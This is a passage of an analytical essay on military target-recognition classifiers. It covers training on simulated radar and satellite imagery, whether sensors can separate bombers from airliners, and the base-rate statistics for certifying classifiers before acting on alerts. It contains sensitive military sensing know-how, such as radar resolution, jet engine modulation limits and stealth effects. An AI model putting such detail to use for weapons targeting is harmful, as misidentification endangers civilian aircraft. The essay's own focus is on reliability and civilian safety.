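The 88% result is more impressive than the 95% result, although it is lower. The vehicles also differ, since SAMPLE and the standard MSTAR test share only five types. The scores of around 99% for networks trained on measured MSTAR images are not a fair comparison either, because the same vehicles and ground appeared in both the training and test images.

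In 2022 Camus and colleagues ran one comparison under nearly equal conditions, with the five shared vehicles, the same range of headings and 386 training images on each side. Their method with MOCEM images scored 64%, and the best method with SAMPLE images scored 55%. Their score rose to 79% when they used all 2,215 of their images from that range of headings. More simulated images, which cost little to make, can therefore help a great deal.

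Detecting a vehicle is easier than identifying it. In *Training Deep Learning Models with Hybrid Datasets for Robust Automatic Target Detection*, Camus, Louvigné and colleagues (2024) placed vehicles simulated with MOCEM in measured radar scenes and trained detectors on the resulting images. On real vehicles in real scenes, their better detector achieved an average precision of 91%, a score that falls when a detector misses targets or reports false ones. The measured data supplied the background, which can be recorded without access to the target.

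### Parked aircraft in satellite images

The largest public test with aircraft uses optical images. Shermeyer, Hossler and colleagues (2020), in *RarePlanes*, combined 253 real satellite scenes, containing about 14,700 aircraft, with 50,000 rendered images containing about 630,000. A company called AI.Reverie made the renderings with the game engine Unreal, using models of 15 locations in varied weather and light. The researchers trained detectors in three ways and tested them on real images. The table gives the average precision for one of their two networks:

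| Training | Finding any aircraft | Sorting civil aircraft into small, medium and large |
|---|---|---|
| All the real training images | 96.8% | 92.2% |
| Rendered images only | 87.0% | 59.1% |
| Rendered images, then about 10% of the real ones | 95.3% | 89.2% |

Training on rendered images alone was nearly good enough for finding aircraft but much worse for sorting them, even into groups that differ by wingspan. In some of the errors, the network mistook snow patches, ground markings and airport vehicles for aircraft. Adding a small share of real images restored most of the lost accuracy.

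Shermeyer and colleagues did not report results for a detector trained on the 10% of real images alone, so the table can't show how much the rendered images added. The table also gives no results for bombers. According to *Aerial Image Object Detection With Vision Transformer Detector (ViTDet)* (2023), bombers are the least common of the seven aircraft roles in the real RarePlanes images, and the published sorting test covered only civil transports.

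IQT Labs, part of a non-profit investment firm that serves US intelligence agencies, studied the military types in a follow-up, *Synthesizing Robustness*. The team ran CycleGAN on the rendered images as a "realism-filter". The most visible changes were in the surroundings, where the light became warmer and drier ground often replaced grass.

Van Etten's *Synthesizing Robustness YOLTv4 Results Part 1* reports seven experiments with 14 Russian and Chinese types and a class for all other aircraft. The training set contained 2,087 real aircraft, but only six were MiG-29s. Adding rendered images to the real ones improved the average F1 score somewhat, and filtering the renderings through the GAN made no further difference. A simpler method worked nearly as well as adding renderings. It cut extra training pictures from the real satellite images around the rarest aircraft, with rotations and colour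 changes.

The GAN appeared to help only when Van Etten combined these extra real pictures with GAN-filtered renderings. This scored 0.44, against 0.39 for the best training on real images alone. Each figure has an uncertainty of 0.02, so the difference is about twice as large as chance would typically produce. As Van Etten acknowledges, that is not much after seven attempts, since the best of several results is likely to be partly luck.

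The effect is larger than average for the rarest types. Van Etten gives the results for each type in *Synthesizing Robustness YOLTv4 Results Part 2*.

The score for the MiG-29 rose more than twentyfold when GAN-filtered renderings were added to the extra real pictures, though from a very low starting point. Other types gained little or nothing. The best classifier scored 43% higher at airfields it had seen in training than at new ones. The Xian H-6, a Chinese bomber, was among the types with the largest difference, so the network may have recognised it partly by its surroundings.

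### Starting from six or ten real images

In a 2021 experiment on satellite images, engineers started with even less, assuming that an analyst had only six or ten labelled examples of an object. They bought 3D models, pasted them into satellite images and refined some of the results with CycleGAN. They tested seven kinds of object, mostly construction vehicles and boats, with a helicopter as the only aircraft.

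With six real examples, a detector's average precision was 0.15. Adding 30 unrefined synthetic images raised it to 0.21, while adding 30 GAN-refined images, which looked better to people, raised it only to 0.19. Training the network beforehand on real images of 19 other kinds of vehicle also gave 0.21, without any synthetic images. With that pretraining and ten real examples, adding unrefined images made no difference, and adding GAN-refined ones lowered the score from 0.28 to 0.25.

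Refining the synthetic images with a GAN proved much more useful for choosing a threshold, the level of confidence at which the software shows an image to an analyst. The engineers wanted to keep 95% of the images that contained the object. Six real examples are too few to set a threshold reliably, so they tested the detector on synthetic images instead. One prepared detector had been trained on six real and 30 unrefined synthetic images. It had learned to recognise unrefined images too easily, so the threshold chosen by testing it on them kept only 35% of the real targets. The threshold chosen with GAN-refined images kept 97% and still discarded about half of the images without a target.

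The GAN was trained on no real images of the target. It used images of related objects, such as aeroplanes when the target was a helicopter, to learn how a satellite camera changes the look of a clean computer model. This worked where the radar refiner had failed on unfamiliar vehicles, probably because haze and blur affect most objects in a photograph in much the same way. The errors in a simulated radar echo depend more on the target's shape.

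### Where the information came from

These experiments support the information argument against GANs, but not the conclusion that synthetic data cannot relieve the shortage. In the radar experiments, three-dimensional models supplied the vehicles' shapes and simulators supplied the physics of reflection. Classifiers trained with these simulated images and no measured images of the targets reached 88% accuracy. In the satellite experiments, the shapes again came from three-dimensional models, while the GANs added light, ground colour and camera effects learned from real images. Wang and colleagues' GAN did add views of the target itself, but only between measured views that were already close together.

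Boulanin and James Johnson were therefore right that synthetic data could ease the bottleneck, but mostly wrong about which tool would do it. Browne and colleagues were right that a simulator leaves out what its developers don't know, but the loss can be moderate. Vehicle models with errors of 30 or 40 cm were still accurate enough to train a useful, if unreliable, classifier.

A foreign bomber has no rotating turret, which makes it easier to model than a tank, but its coatings and engine ducts add difficulty. A wave can bounce many times inside a duct before it escapes, whereas the Salsa experiment simulated at most five bounces and assumed ordinary materials. None of these experiments tested whether a classifier trained only on simulated images could recognise such an aircraft.

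All of the targets were also on the ground or on water. Developers who simulated the range profiles of a bomber in flight would still need some measured profiles to test the classifier.

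## Can a sensor tell a bomber from an airliner?

Boulanin expected deep learning systems to learn, without being told, how a strategic bomber differs from a commercial aeroplane. This works only if the sensor records a difference. A long-range warning radar records very little about an aircraft, while a radar that uses a wide range of frequencies can measure its length and locate parts of its structure. Neither radar shows what the aircraft is for, and air forces fly hundreds of aircraft based on airliner designs.

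### Size, speed and engines

The figures below are rounded, and they vary somewhat between versions of each aircraft.

| Aircraft | Length | Wingspan | Cruising speed | Engines | Closest overlap with the other group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B-52H (US bomber) | 48.5 m | 56.4 m | 820 km/h | 8 jets | Wingspan and speed of large airliners |
| B-2 (US bomber) | 21.0 m | 52.4 m | 900 km/h | 4 jets, inside the wing | Wingspan and speed only |
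| Tu-95MS (Russian bomber) | 46.2 m | 50.1 m | 710 km/h | 4 turboprops | Length and wingspan of mid-sized jets |
| Tu-160 (Russian bomber), wings spread | 54.1 m | 55.7 m | 960 km/h | 4 jets | Boeing 787-8 in size |
| H-6K (Chinese bomber) | 34.8 m | 33.0 m | 770 km/h | 2 jets | Boeing 737-700 in size and engine count |
| Boeing 737-700 | 33.6 m | 35.8 m | 830 km/h | 2 jets | H-6K |
| Boeing 767-300ER | 54.9 m | 47.6 m | 850 km/h | 2 jets | Tu-160 in length, B-52H in speed |
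| Boeing 787-8 | 56.7 m | 60.1 m | 900 km/h | 2 jets | Tu-160 in size, B-2 in speed |
| Boeing 747-400 | 70.7 m | 64.4 m | 910 km/h | 4 jets | Tu-160 and B-2 in engine count |
| ATR 72 | 27.2 m | 27.1 m | 510 km/h | 2 turboprops | None |

Speed is a poor way to tell a bomber from an airliner, because most of these bombers cruise within about 60 km/h of some jet airliner. The Tu-95 is the easiest to pick out, since it flies slower than the jets but is far larger and faster than a propeller airliner like the ATR 72. The Tu-160 can reach about twice the speed of sound, unlike any airliner in service, but it would fly most of a long mission at ordinary jet speeds.

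The H-6K and the 737-700 differ by only 1.2 metres in length and 2.8 metres in wingspan. The H-6 descends from the Soviet Tu-16 bomber, which was also the basis for an airliner. In the 1950s the Tupolev design bureau made the Tu-104 by putting a new fuselage on the Tu-16's wings, engines and tail.

Anyone close enough to see these aircraft could still tell most of them apart. The B-52 has eight engines in pairs under its wings, the B-2 has no tail, and the H-6 carries its engines against the fuselage instead of in pods. But an air-defence crew usually has to decide from much further away.

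### From a moving point to a profile

A radar can separate two parts of an aircraft if their echoes arrive far enough apart in time. An echo from a part that is ΔR further away has to cover the extra distance twice, so it arrives 2ΔR/c later, where c is the speed of light. Signal processing can compress a radar pulse to a duration of about 1/B, where B is its bandwidth, the spread of frequencies it contains. The two echoes are therefore distinct when 2ΔR/c is at least 1/B, which gives the range resolution:

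ΔR = c / 2B

With a bandwidth of 150 MHz, this is 300,000,000 / (2 × 150,000,000), or 1 metre. The table applies the formula to typical warning radars and to radars used in trials in 1992 and 1993, which NATO's *Non-Cooperative Air Target Identification Using Radar* (1998) describes.

| Radar | Bandwidth | Range resolution | Range cells along a 787-8 seen nose-on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over-the-horizon warning radar, typical | 10 kHz | 15 km | Less than 1 |
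| Long-range surveillance radar, typical | 1 MHz | 150 m | Less than 1 |
| Example above | 150 MHz | 1 m | 57 |
| MPR and RAMSES, short-range mobile radars | 200 MHz | 0.75 m | 76 |
| BYSON, British long-range radar | 400 MHz | 0.375 m | 151 |
| TIRA, German long-range radar | 800 MHz | 0.19 m | 302 |

Every aircraft in the first table appears as a single point to a radar with 1 MHz of bandwidth. The radar's side-to-side resolution is no better, because a beam one degree wide is about 5 km across at a distance of 300 km. The radar can measure the point's position and speed, often its height, and the strength of the echo, but no classifier, however well trained, can recover a wing shape from such data. A NATO research group considered whether fluctuations in echo strength could identify aircraft and concluded that they would probably separate only broad classes, such as jets and propeller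 aircraft.

(The B-2 is a special case. It reflects so little energy towards the radar that a crew is more likely to miss it than to mistake it for an airliner.)

With a resolution of 1 metre or better, the radar can record a range profile in which the nose, engines, wing roots and tail may each produce a peak. The profile measures length when the aircraft faces the radar and wingspan when it is side-on. A B-2 would span about 21 metres of range from the front and 52 from the side, and no airliner has those proportions. The radar has to estimate the aircraft's heading before it can use these dimensions.

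NATO reports that the group found range profiles "highly promising" for aircraft at least as large as a fighter, from all viewing angles and with only moderate signal strength. The detailed results went into reports classified as NATO secret. According to the open volume, modelling is the only practical way to get signatures of hostile aircraft.

Wide bandwidth increases the computing required, however. Brient and colleagues point out that long-range radars scan large areas too quickly for full high-resolution grids to be processed with a reasonable amount of computing, which is why they use range profiles instead. A radar could also search with a narrow bandwidth and switch to a wide one for a few selected aircraft.

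### Counting engine blades by radar

Radar can also identify an aircraft by its engines. Some of the radar wave enters the intake, reaches the spinning compressor blades and reflects back out. Each blade changes the echo slightly as it passes, so the echo varies at a frequency equal to the number of blades multiplied by the rotation rate. With 38 blades and 50 turns a second, that is

38 × 50 = 1,900 Hz

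Motion towards the radar shifts the frequency of the whole echo (the Doppler shift). For an aircraft approaching at 250 metres a second, a radar with a 10-centimetre wavelength measures a shift of 2 × 250 / 0.1, or 5,000 Hz. The airframe produces a strong line at 5,000 Hz, and the blades add weaker lines 1,900 Hz to either side, at 3,100 and 6,900 Hz. Further lines can appear at larger multiples of 1,900 Hz from the airframe line.

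Engineers call this jet engine modulation. According to *Doppler Spectral Characteristics of Aircraft Radar Targets at S Band*, its frequencies usually exceed 1,000 Hz, far above those of propellers. Each of the Tu-95's propellers, for example, has four blades and turns about 12.5 times a second, which produces a frequency of about 50 Hz. *JEM modeling and measurement for radar target identification* (Bell and Grubbs, 1993) reported that several experimental radars had already identified aircraft by their jet engine modulation.

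A single line does not identify the engine, because an engine with 36 blades would also produce 1,900 Hz if it turned 52.8 times a second. Two rows of blades on the same shaft are more informative, because the ratio of their frequencies depends only on the blade counts, not the throttle setting. *A study on the aircraft target classification and localization with ground radar*, a Korean dissertation, presents an algorithm that estimates the number of blades from the echo, so that the radar can infer the engine type and then the aircraft.

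To detect modulation from a jet engine, the radar needs a line of sight to the blades inside it. According to RF Cafe's *Electronic Warfare and Radar Systems Engineering Handbook*, there may be no modulation to detect if the viewing angle is too far from head-on or tail-on and the engine casing shields the blades. Propellers have no casing, so their modulation gets stronger towards the side. Stealth aircraft hide their engines even from the front. The B-2, for example, uses curved intake ducts.

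Long-range radars also normally send pulses too slowly for this method. To record lines up to 1,900 Hz on both sides of the airframe line without confusing them, a radar must send at least 3,800 pulses a second. A radar that searches out to 400 km normally waits 2.7 milliseconds for echoes to return before it sends the next pulse, so it can send at most 375 a second. At that rate, lines from different parts of the spectrum overlap. NATO therefore recommends the method for radars that track a chosen target, including those on fighters, and warns of severe problems for surveillance radars.

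In April 1989 its research group tested engine modulation on 23 aircraft of 16 types, using six radars at Greding, Germany. The group found that the method was powerful but needed a strong signal and a suitable angle.

Even correctly identifying the engine may not show whether an aircraft is a bomber or an airliner. The B-52H uses a military version of the engine that powered many Boeing 707 and DC-8 airliners, although the US Air Force plans to replace it with one derived from a business-jet engine. The H-6K's engine belongs to the same Russian family as those of the Il-62M and Tu-154M airliners. Engine lines are better for ruling aircraft out. For example, if the lines match a 787's engines, the aircraft is not an H-6.

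### Imaging an aircraft in flight

An ISAR image adds a cross-range dimension to the range profile. When an aircraft turns relative to the radar, one wingtip moves slightly towards the radar and the other away from it, so their echoes have different Doppler shifts. The radar uses these differences to spread the parts of the aircraft sideways. If the wavelength is λ and the aircraft turns through an angle Δθ (in radians) during the measurement, the cross-range resolution is

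λ / 2Δθ

At a wavelength of 3 centimetres, an aircraft must turn 0.015 radians, or about 0.9 degrees, relative to the radar to give a resolution of 1 metre. The radar's view of the aircraft changes as it flies past, so it doesn't have to change course. At 250 metres a second and a distance of 100 km, an aircraft flying straight across the line of sight turns through that angle in six seconds. If its course is only 10 degrees off a direct approach, it takes about 35 seconds.

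An aircraft flying straight at the radar hardly turns, apart from small movements in yaw and pitch, so ISAR is least dependable during a direct approach, one of the most threatening situations. Sudden manoeuvres are also a problem because they blur the image unless the software can correct for them.

The NATO group made ISAR images of fighters in 1993, in trials with 15 aircraft of 13 types and about 30 hours of flying. It called identification from these images less satisfactory than expected, but could not give a definite answer because the database was too small. It also judged that the method could not yet run in real time aboard a fighter. Computers have since become much faster, but ISAR still needs the aircraft to turn.

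### What a transponder's silence proves

An aircraft can also identify itself. Air traffic controllers use a second kind of radar that sends a radio query, and an airliner's transponder replies with a four-digit code and its altitude. Military IFF works similarly but encrypts the query and the reply.

A civil transponder reply is weaker evidence of identity than a valid encrypted one, because military aircraft also carry civil transponders and can send false codes. NATO notes that a failure to reply does not positively identify an aircraft as hostile or neutral.

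An airliner's transponder occasionally stops replying in flight. In March 2014 this happened to Malaysia Airlines flight MH370, a Boeing 777, which flew on while military radar continued to record its path. A missing reply should therefore raise a crew's suspicion by an amount that depends on how much more often bombers fly without a transponder than airliners do.

Controllers can compare the aircraft's track with flight plans. A match is evidence that the aircraft is an airliner, particularly if radar has followed it since it took off from a civil airport. A mismatch can have an innocent explanation, such as a detour around a storm or a plan that never reached the military. NATO's volume predicts that a future identification system will combine all of this with radar signatures, intercepted radio emissions and the aircraft's behaviour.

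If there is time, an air force can send a fighter. A pilot who flies alongside can read an airline's name on the fuselage, which is better evidence than anything the radar provides.

### When an airliner is a military aircraft

Even perfect recognition of the airframe would leave a harder problem, since several military aircraft are modified airliners:

| Airliner design | Military version | Role | Visible differences |
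|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing 707 | E-3 (US) | Radar aircraft | Rotating dome above the fuselage |
| Boeing 707 | E-6B (US) | Nuclear command post and radio relay to submarines | Pods on the wingtips |
| Boeing 737 | P-8A (US) | Armed sea patrol | Weapons bay, swept-back wingtips |
| Boeing 747 | E-4B (US) | Command post for national leaders | Hump behind the upper deck |
| Boeing 767 | KC-46A (US) | Tanker | Refuelling boom under the tail |
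| Il-18 | Il-38 (Russia) | Sea patrol | Long boom at the tail |
| Il-86 | Il-80 (Russia) | Nuclear command post | No cabin windows, fairing on top |
| Tu-214 | Tu-214R (Russia) | Reconnaissance | Sensor housings on the fuselage |

A system that labels a P-8A "Boeing 737" has recognised the airframe correctly, but a crew that took the label to mean "civilian" would be wrong. The P-8A can carry torpedoes and anti-ship missiles. A network trained to recognise the P-8A could also mistake an airliner for one, because thousands of airliners share its shape.

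Some of these differences are large enough for a sensor to detect. The E-3's dome is easy to see in an overhead photograph and should alter a range profile. Missing windows are much harder to detect by radar. The airframe alone is now good evidence that a 707 or an Il-86 is military, because hardly any airline still flies them, but airlines do still fly the 737, 747 and 767.

The problem will persist as these fleets change. The US Air Force chose the 747-8 as the basis for the E-4B's replacement, and Russia has reportedly been working on a new command post based on the Il-96 airliner. The US Navy, however, plans to transfer the submarine relay mission from the E-6B to a version of the C-130, a propeller transport that looks much less like an airliner.

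Military and civilian flights sometimes look the same from the outside. Governments charter ordinary airliners to carry troops, and these aircraft have the same shape, engines and paint as they do on a holiday flight. A crew could learn about the troops only from intelligence or from the aircraft's operator.

### Recognising parked aircraft from above

Public tests on parked aircraft mostly cover either military types or civil ones:

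| Collection | Sensor | Aircraft | Types |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAR20 | Optical | 22,341 | 20 military |
| FAIR1M | Optical | 29,447 of named types | 10 civil, plus "other" |
| SAR-AIRcraft-1.0 | Satellite radar | 16,463 | 6 civil, plus "other" |

MAR20 includes the B-52, Tu-95 and Tu-160, as well as the E-3 and other military aircraft built on airliner airframes. *SPMR* (2026) reports that MAR20 has 3,842 images, about two-thirds of them for testing, and *ORDR-DETR* (2026) notes that many of its aircraft types differ only in subtle structural details. FAIR1M covers 34 airports, and *FAIR1M* (2021) describes its ten aircraft types as the most common in civil aviation.

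Detectors do well on MAR20, where *Enhancing Fine-grained Object Detection in Aerial Images via Orthogonal Mapping* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) reports an average precision of 84.7% across the 20 types. The same method averaged 52% across FAIR1M's ten airliners, with 83% for the Boeing 747, 42% for the 737 and 20% for the 777. The two averages aren't directly comparable because the images come from different places. The aircraft in MAR20 also vary more in shape, since it mixes fighters with bombers and transports, while most airliners share the same basic layout. The 777 remained difficult in *Balanced Hierarchical Contrastive Learning with Decoupled Queries for Fine-grained Object Detection* (2025), which reports 22% for it and 84% for the 747 on a newer version of FAIR1M.

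Huang and Mayer (2026), in *Not All Confusion Is Equal*, studied why networks confuse particular airliners. They used satellite images with pixels of about 0.5 or 0.8 metres and measured each aircraft's length and wingspan from the box drawn around it. The Airbus A330 and the Boeing 787 were almost impossible to separate by size, with their size distributions scoring 0.945 on a scale from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical). More training images would not reduce this overlap, though finer details of the aircraft might separate them.

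The A220 and A350 barely overlapped in size, yet the network's predictions for them were uncertain. When Huang and Mayer gave the network more of the difficult examples, a measure of its uncertainty fell by 53%. Part of that drop may have come from predicting the A350 more often, since the network's score for the A220 fell on new images.

The network never ranked "Boeing 777" or "ARJ21", a Chinese regional jet, as its first choice because it had too little training data for them. Showing it the 27 training images that contained an ARJ21 about ten times as often raised the average precision for that type on new images from zero to 13.9%. A classifier trained on few images of a bomber might likewise never identify it, even if the bomber's shape were unmistakable.

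Their measurements also allow a rough estimate for bombers. For an airliner with a single common version, the measured size varied by about 6.2%, mostly because of measurement error. Suppose the same error applies to a Tu-160 with its wings spread and to a 787-8. It would be about 3.4 metres in length and 3.6 metres in wingspan, and the aircraft differ by 2.6 and 4.4 metres. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the separation in units of error is

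d = √[(2.6/3.4)² + (4.4/3.6)²] ≈ 1.4

With equal numbers of both aircraft, the best possible rule based on size alone would be wrong about 24% of the time. The result is nearly the same for the H-6K and the 737-700. Size alone is therefore not enough, but a network that could also detect the engines and the shape of the wings should do much better.

### The tests that include both kinds

*Concurrent Segmentation and Object Detection CNNs for Aircraft Detection and Identification* (Grosgeorge, Arbelot and colleagues, 2020) came closest to testing whether a network can tell bombers from airliners. The team, at the French company Earthcube, trained a network to sort aircraft in satellite images into six functional classes, including "bomber" and "civilian", and then into 61 types. They tested it on 689 aircraft in 30 images of places it had not seen in training. Of the aircraft it detected properly,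 it classified 91% correctly by function and 80% by type.

That leaves about one in eleven with the wrong function, but the paper doesn't report how many bombers the network classified as civilian or how many civilian aircraft it classified as bombers. The only confusion it describes is between small aircraft and combat aircraft. With 91% accuracy, the network could have confused very few bombers with airliners or, if the test contained few bombers, a worrying share of them.

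*Hierarchical Fine-Grained Aerial Object Detection* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) made a larger test possible by merging MAR20 and FAIR1M into one collection of 51,788 aircraft, with 30 types grouped into military and civil branches. However, the usual score for a branch is the average score of its types, so mistaking a Tu-160 for a Tu-95 counts as much as mistaking it for a 787.

In the merged dataset, every military type comes from MAR20 and every civil type from FAIR1M, so a network could tell military from civil aircraft by differences between the two sets of images, such as the kind of airfield or the sharpness of the picture, instead of the aircraft themselves. A fair test would need bombers and airliners photographed by the same satellites, preferably at airfields that both use.

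High scores may also come from poor data. Saeed, Atif and colleagues (2024), in *Intelligent Known and Novel Aircraft Recognition*, obtained a perfect score on MTARSI, a widely used set of overhead aircraft images, and then found identical pictures in the training and test sets. On a version with fewer errors, the F1 score was 0.84. Some images labelled C-40, a military transport based on the 737, showed Boeing 777s and 747s, and the "airliner" class contained up to ten types of aircraft. The people who made the dataset had trouble telling military from civilian aircraft, which is what the software was supposed to learn.

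Saeed and colleagues tested a network that recognises a new type from five example images, using labels that pilots and satellite-image specialists had helped to correct. It reached an F1 score of 0.86 for naming types, but all the networks they tried did poorly on the RC-135, a spy plane closely related to the 707. They also treat familiar types as friends and unfamiliar ones as foes, so an airliner would be classed as a foe if its type were missing from the library.

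*Towards Autonomous Aircraft Surveillance from Nanosatellites* (2026) reports more than 95% accuracy for nearly all of its 22 classes, which include the B-52 and the E-3. The exception was runways, at 37%. These results are good evidence that a small network can recognise distinctive military aircraft from above, but they don't show how often it confuses bombers with airliners.

Satellite radar images are harder to read. The images in the SAR-AIRcraft-1.0 dataset come from China's Gaofen-3 satellite and have a resolution of 1 metre. *An Interpretable Two-Stage Feature Decomposition Method for Deep Learning-based SAR ATR* (2025) reports that average accuracy on the six named airliners rose from 63.5% with the smallest training set to 90.7% with the largest. *MS-Net* (2023) uses a collection of radar images of 17 aircraft types, six of which are named civil aircraft. The paper identifies the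 other eleven only by the letters A to K, so outsiders cannot tell whether any is a bomber.

### Radar tests on aircraft in flight

There is much less public evidence on aircraft in flight. The best results on measured data come from *Robust HRRP Recognition under Interrupted Sampling Repeater Jamming*, which tested a network on the range profiles of five civil airliners. The radar's 320 MHz bandwidth gave a resolution of about 0.47 metres. The test added simulated jamming, which records the radar's signal and sends parts of it back. The network identified the aircraft correctly 97.3% of the time under kinds of jamming it had trained on and 89.0% of the time under new kinds.

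Even under new jamming, the network recognised both the Airbus A319 and the A320 more than 89% of the time, although their lengths differ by less than 4 metres. If range profiles can separate those two, they can probably separate many bombers from airliners when the signal is strong. But the researchers divided the profiles into training and test sets at random by viewing angle, so the test doesn't show how well the network would do on a separate flight.

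The B-2 and Tu-160 were tested separately from the airliners, in a simulated set with four other military aircraft. The same method scored 97.2% on that set, and 84.3% under new jamming. Merging the two sets would not produce a valid test of bombers against airliners, because every bomber profile is simulated and every airliner profile is measured. A network could score well by learning to tell simulated profiles from measured ones.

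Other radar experiments leave the same gap. *Teaching large language models to see in radar* used measured profiles of only three aircraft, an Antonov transport, a Yak-42 airliner and a Cessna business jet. The ISAR experiment in *A Multiple Radar Approach for Automatic Target Recognition of Aircraft* used simulated images of seven fighter types. With one radar and little noise, accuracy for each type was between 96% and 99%. At the highest of three noise levels, it fell to between 43% and 77% with one radar but was at least 91% with three radars viewing the aircraft from different sides.

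Those scores probably overstate how well the method would work in real use, because the simulated images were only one degree apart and were split between training and testing. The researchers also wanted to include stealth aircraft, but left them out because they could not find trustworthy information about the coatings.

None of these radar experiments includes measured data from both bombers and airliners. Armed forces may have run such a test in secret, since the NATO trials show that they can collect measured data on their own aircraft. A useful public test would check whether a classifier can tell the H-6K from the 737, the Tu-160 from the 787, and a P-8A from ordinary 737s. It would report bombers mistaken for airliners separately from airliners mistaken for bombers, because the two errors have very different consequences.

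## When is an accurate classifier reliable enough to act on?

Suppose a classifier in that test told bombers from airliners correctly 99% of the time. Airliners could still trigger most of the bomber alerts it gave an air-defence crew, because almost every aircraft in the sky is civilian.

### Two bombers among 2,000 aircraft

Imagine an air-defence network that tracks 2,000 aircraft in a day, two of them hostile bombers. The base rate of bombers is therefore 0.1%. The network's classifier detects 99% of bombers and has a false alarm rate of 1%, so on average it flags

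2 × 0.99 = 1.98 bombers

1,998 × 0.01 = 19.98 civilian aircraft

About 9% of alerts, or 1.98 / (1.98 + 19.98), are correct. With a false alarm rate of 0.1%, the classifier would flag only about two civilian aircraft, and about half of its alerts would be correct. Detecting every military aircraft would raise the original 9% only to 9.1%.

Whether 9% is good enough depends on what the crew does next. The rule for a leader deciding whether to retaliate works here too. If p is the probability that the alert is right, C_false the harm from acting against a civilian aircraft and C_miss the harm from ignoring a bomber, the crew should act only if

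p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

If the action is to send a fighter for a closer look, a false alarm wastes some fuel and a pilot's time. Suppose that is one-fiftieth of the harm from ignoring a bomber. The flight is then justified if the alert has more than a 1/51, or about 2%, chance of being correct, so a 9% chance is easily enough. If the action is to fire, and firing by mistake does nine times as much harm as ignoring a bomber, the chance must exceed 90%, far above the alert's 9%.

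For a given threshold, the highest acceptable false alarm rate f follows from the detection rate D and the base rate π:

f < D × π/(1 − π) × C_miss/C_false

In the example, D × π/(1 − π) is 0.99 × 2/1,998, or about 1 in 1,000. With a cost ratio of nine, the limit is about 1 in 9,000. The last column below gives the number of error-free trials needed to demonstrate each rate.

| Cost of a false shot compared with a miss | p must exceed | Highest acceptable false alarm rate | Civilian trials needed without an error |
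|---|---|---|---|
| One-ninth | 10% | 1 in 112 | 340 |
| Equal | 50% | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 9 times | 90% | 1 in 9,000 | 27,000 |
| 99 times | 99% | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 |

These values for the harm of each error are invented, and the choice between them matters more than most improvements in the software. A government that expects every bomber to carry nuclear weapons may consider a miss much worse than a false shot, and a mediocre classifier would then be reliable enough to act on. Even with the 90% threshold, a government would accept shooting down up to one airliner for every nine bombers.

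How reliable a classifier must be depends on what it is used for, so nobody can certify one as reliable in general. A classifier that is good enough to sort satellite images for an analyst may be far too unreliable to select targets for a missile. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that a criticism of one type of military AI system doesn't always apply to another.

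### Proving a rate of 1 in 9,000

If a classifier's actual false alarm rate is f, its chance of completing n independent civilian trials without an error is (1 − f)ⁿ. Testers commonly want a classifier that is too unreliable to have at most a 5% chance of passing. Setting (1 − f)ⁿ = 0.05 gives n ≈ 3/f, which statisticians call the rule of three. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 9,000, testers need about 27,000 civilian trials without an error. If the classifier makes one error, they need about 43,000 trials in total.

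A classifier that only just meets the standard has a 5% chance of passing. To have a 90% chance, it would need an actual false alarm rate of about 1 in 256,000, so developers have to aim for a much lower rate than the one they want to prove.

The public tests are far too small to show whether a classifier is reliable enough to act on. Even if all 689 aircraft in Earthcube's test had been civilian and the network had made no errors, the result would have shown only that the false alarm rate was below about 1 in 230.

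The network in the example would track 27,000 airliners in two weeks, but getting 27,000 independent trials is harder. A radar may record hundreds of profiles during one flight, but they are too alike to count as separate trials. The same aircraft also fly the same routes repeatedly. If the 27,000 tracks came from 3,000 aircraft that flew nine times each, and errors depended entirely on the individual aircraft, the test would provide only 3,000 independent trials. A test run over two quiet weeks in summer would also include no winter weather and probably no jamming.

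Measuring the detection rate takes far fewer trials than measuring the false alarm rate. By the same rule, about 300 independent observations of bombers without a miss would show that a classifier misses fewer than 1% of them. Collecting that many could be impossible for a new foreign type. The limit on false alarms, however, is not very sensitive to the detection rate. If the classifier found only half the bombers, the limit would tighten from 1 in 9,000 to about 1 in 18,000. A state could therefore establish that its classifier is fairly safe for airliners well before it knew how many bombers the classifier would miss.

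### Whether synthetic trials count

A simulator could produce 27,000 airliners overnight, but the trials would measure how often the classifier errs on simulated airliners. Let δ be the largest amount by which the simulator misstates the frequency of any group of signatures. Then

f_real ≤ f_sim + δ

A million error-free synthetic trials would show that f_sim is below about 3 in a million. They would prove the required rate for real aircraft only if δ were also known to be below about 1 in 9,000. Establishing that would take many measured signatures, and it would be at least as useful to test the classifier directly on them.

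The gap can be large in practice. In the satellite experiment with six real examples, even the threshold chosen with GAN-refined images missed the intended share of real targets by two percentage points. That error is small enough for a rough threshold, but it is about 180 times as large as 1 in 9,000.

Synthetic trials are more useful for finding failures than for ruling them out. Even if the simulator is imperfect, testers can check the failures it produces against real recordings. If a classifier mistakes simulated airliners for bombers mainly when they approach nose-on, for example, testers can record more real airliners from that angle. For bombers that nobody can measure, synthetic trials may be the only ones available, in which case the detection rate remains an estimate.

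### A second sensor

Two sensors together could be reliable enough to act on even if neither is alone. Suppose the crew acts only if two classifiers, each with 99% detection and a 1% false alarm rate, both report a bomber. If their errors are independent, both will mistake the same airliner for a bomber 1 time in 10,000 (0.01 × 0.01). An alert is then right 91% of the time, just above the threshold for firing, and the detection rate falls only from 99% to 98%.

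Errors are rarely independent, however. If ρ is the correlation between them, the rate at which both classifiers give a false alarm is

f² + ρf(1 − f)

The table applies this to the example, with the same correlation between the classifiers' misses.

| Correlation ρ | Chance that the second classifier is wrong about an airliner when the first is | Probability that a joint alert is right |
|---|---|---|
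| 0 | 1% | 91% |
| 0.01 | 2% | 83% |
| 0.1 | 11% | 47% |
| 0.5 | 51% | 16% |
| 1 | 100% | 9% |

Even a correlation of 0.1 between the two sensors' errors removes about half of the second sensor's value here, and a correlation that large can easily arise. A radar and a camera both respond to an aircraft's shape, so an airliner that resembles a bomber may fool both. Two classifiers trained on synthetic data from the same three-dimensional model of the bomber can learn the same mistake. Repeated looks from the same radar at the same angle may add almost nothing, because their errors are even more strongly correlated.

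A flight plan or a track that began at a civil airport is a better second source because it doesn't depend on shape. Testers could measure how much better only by running all the sources on the same aircraft and counting how often they fail together. Proving a joint failure rate of 1 in 9,000 still takes 27,000 trials.

### How a crisis changes the calculation

The base rate is easier to work with in the form of odds:

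odds after an alert = odds before the alert × D/f

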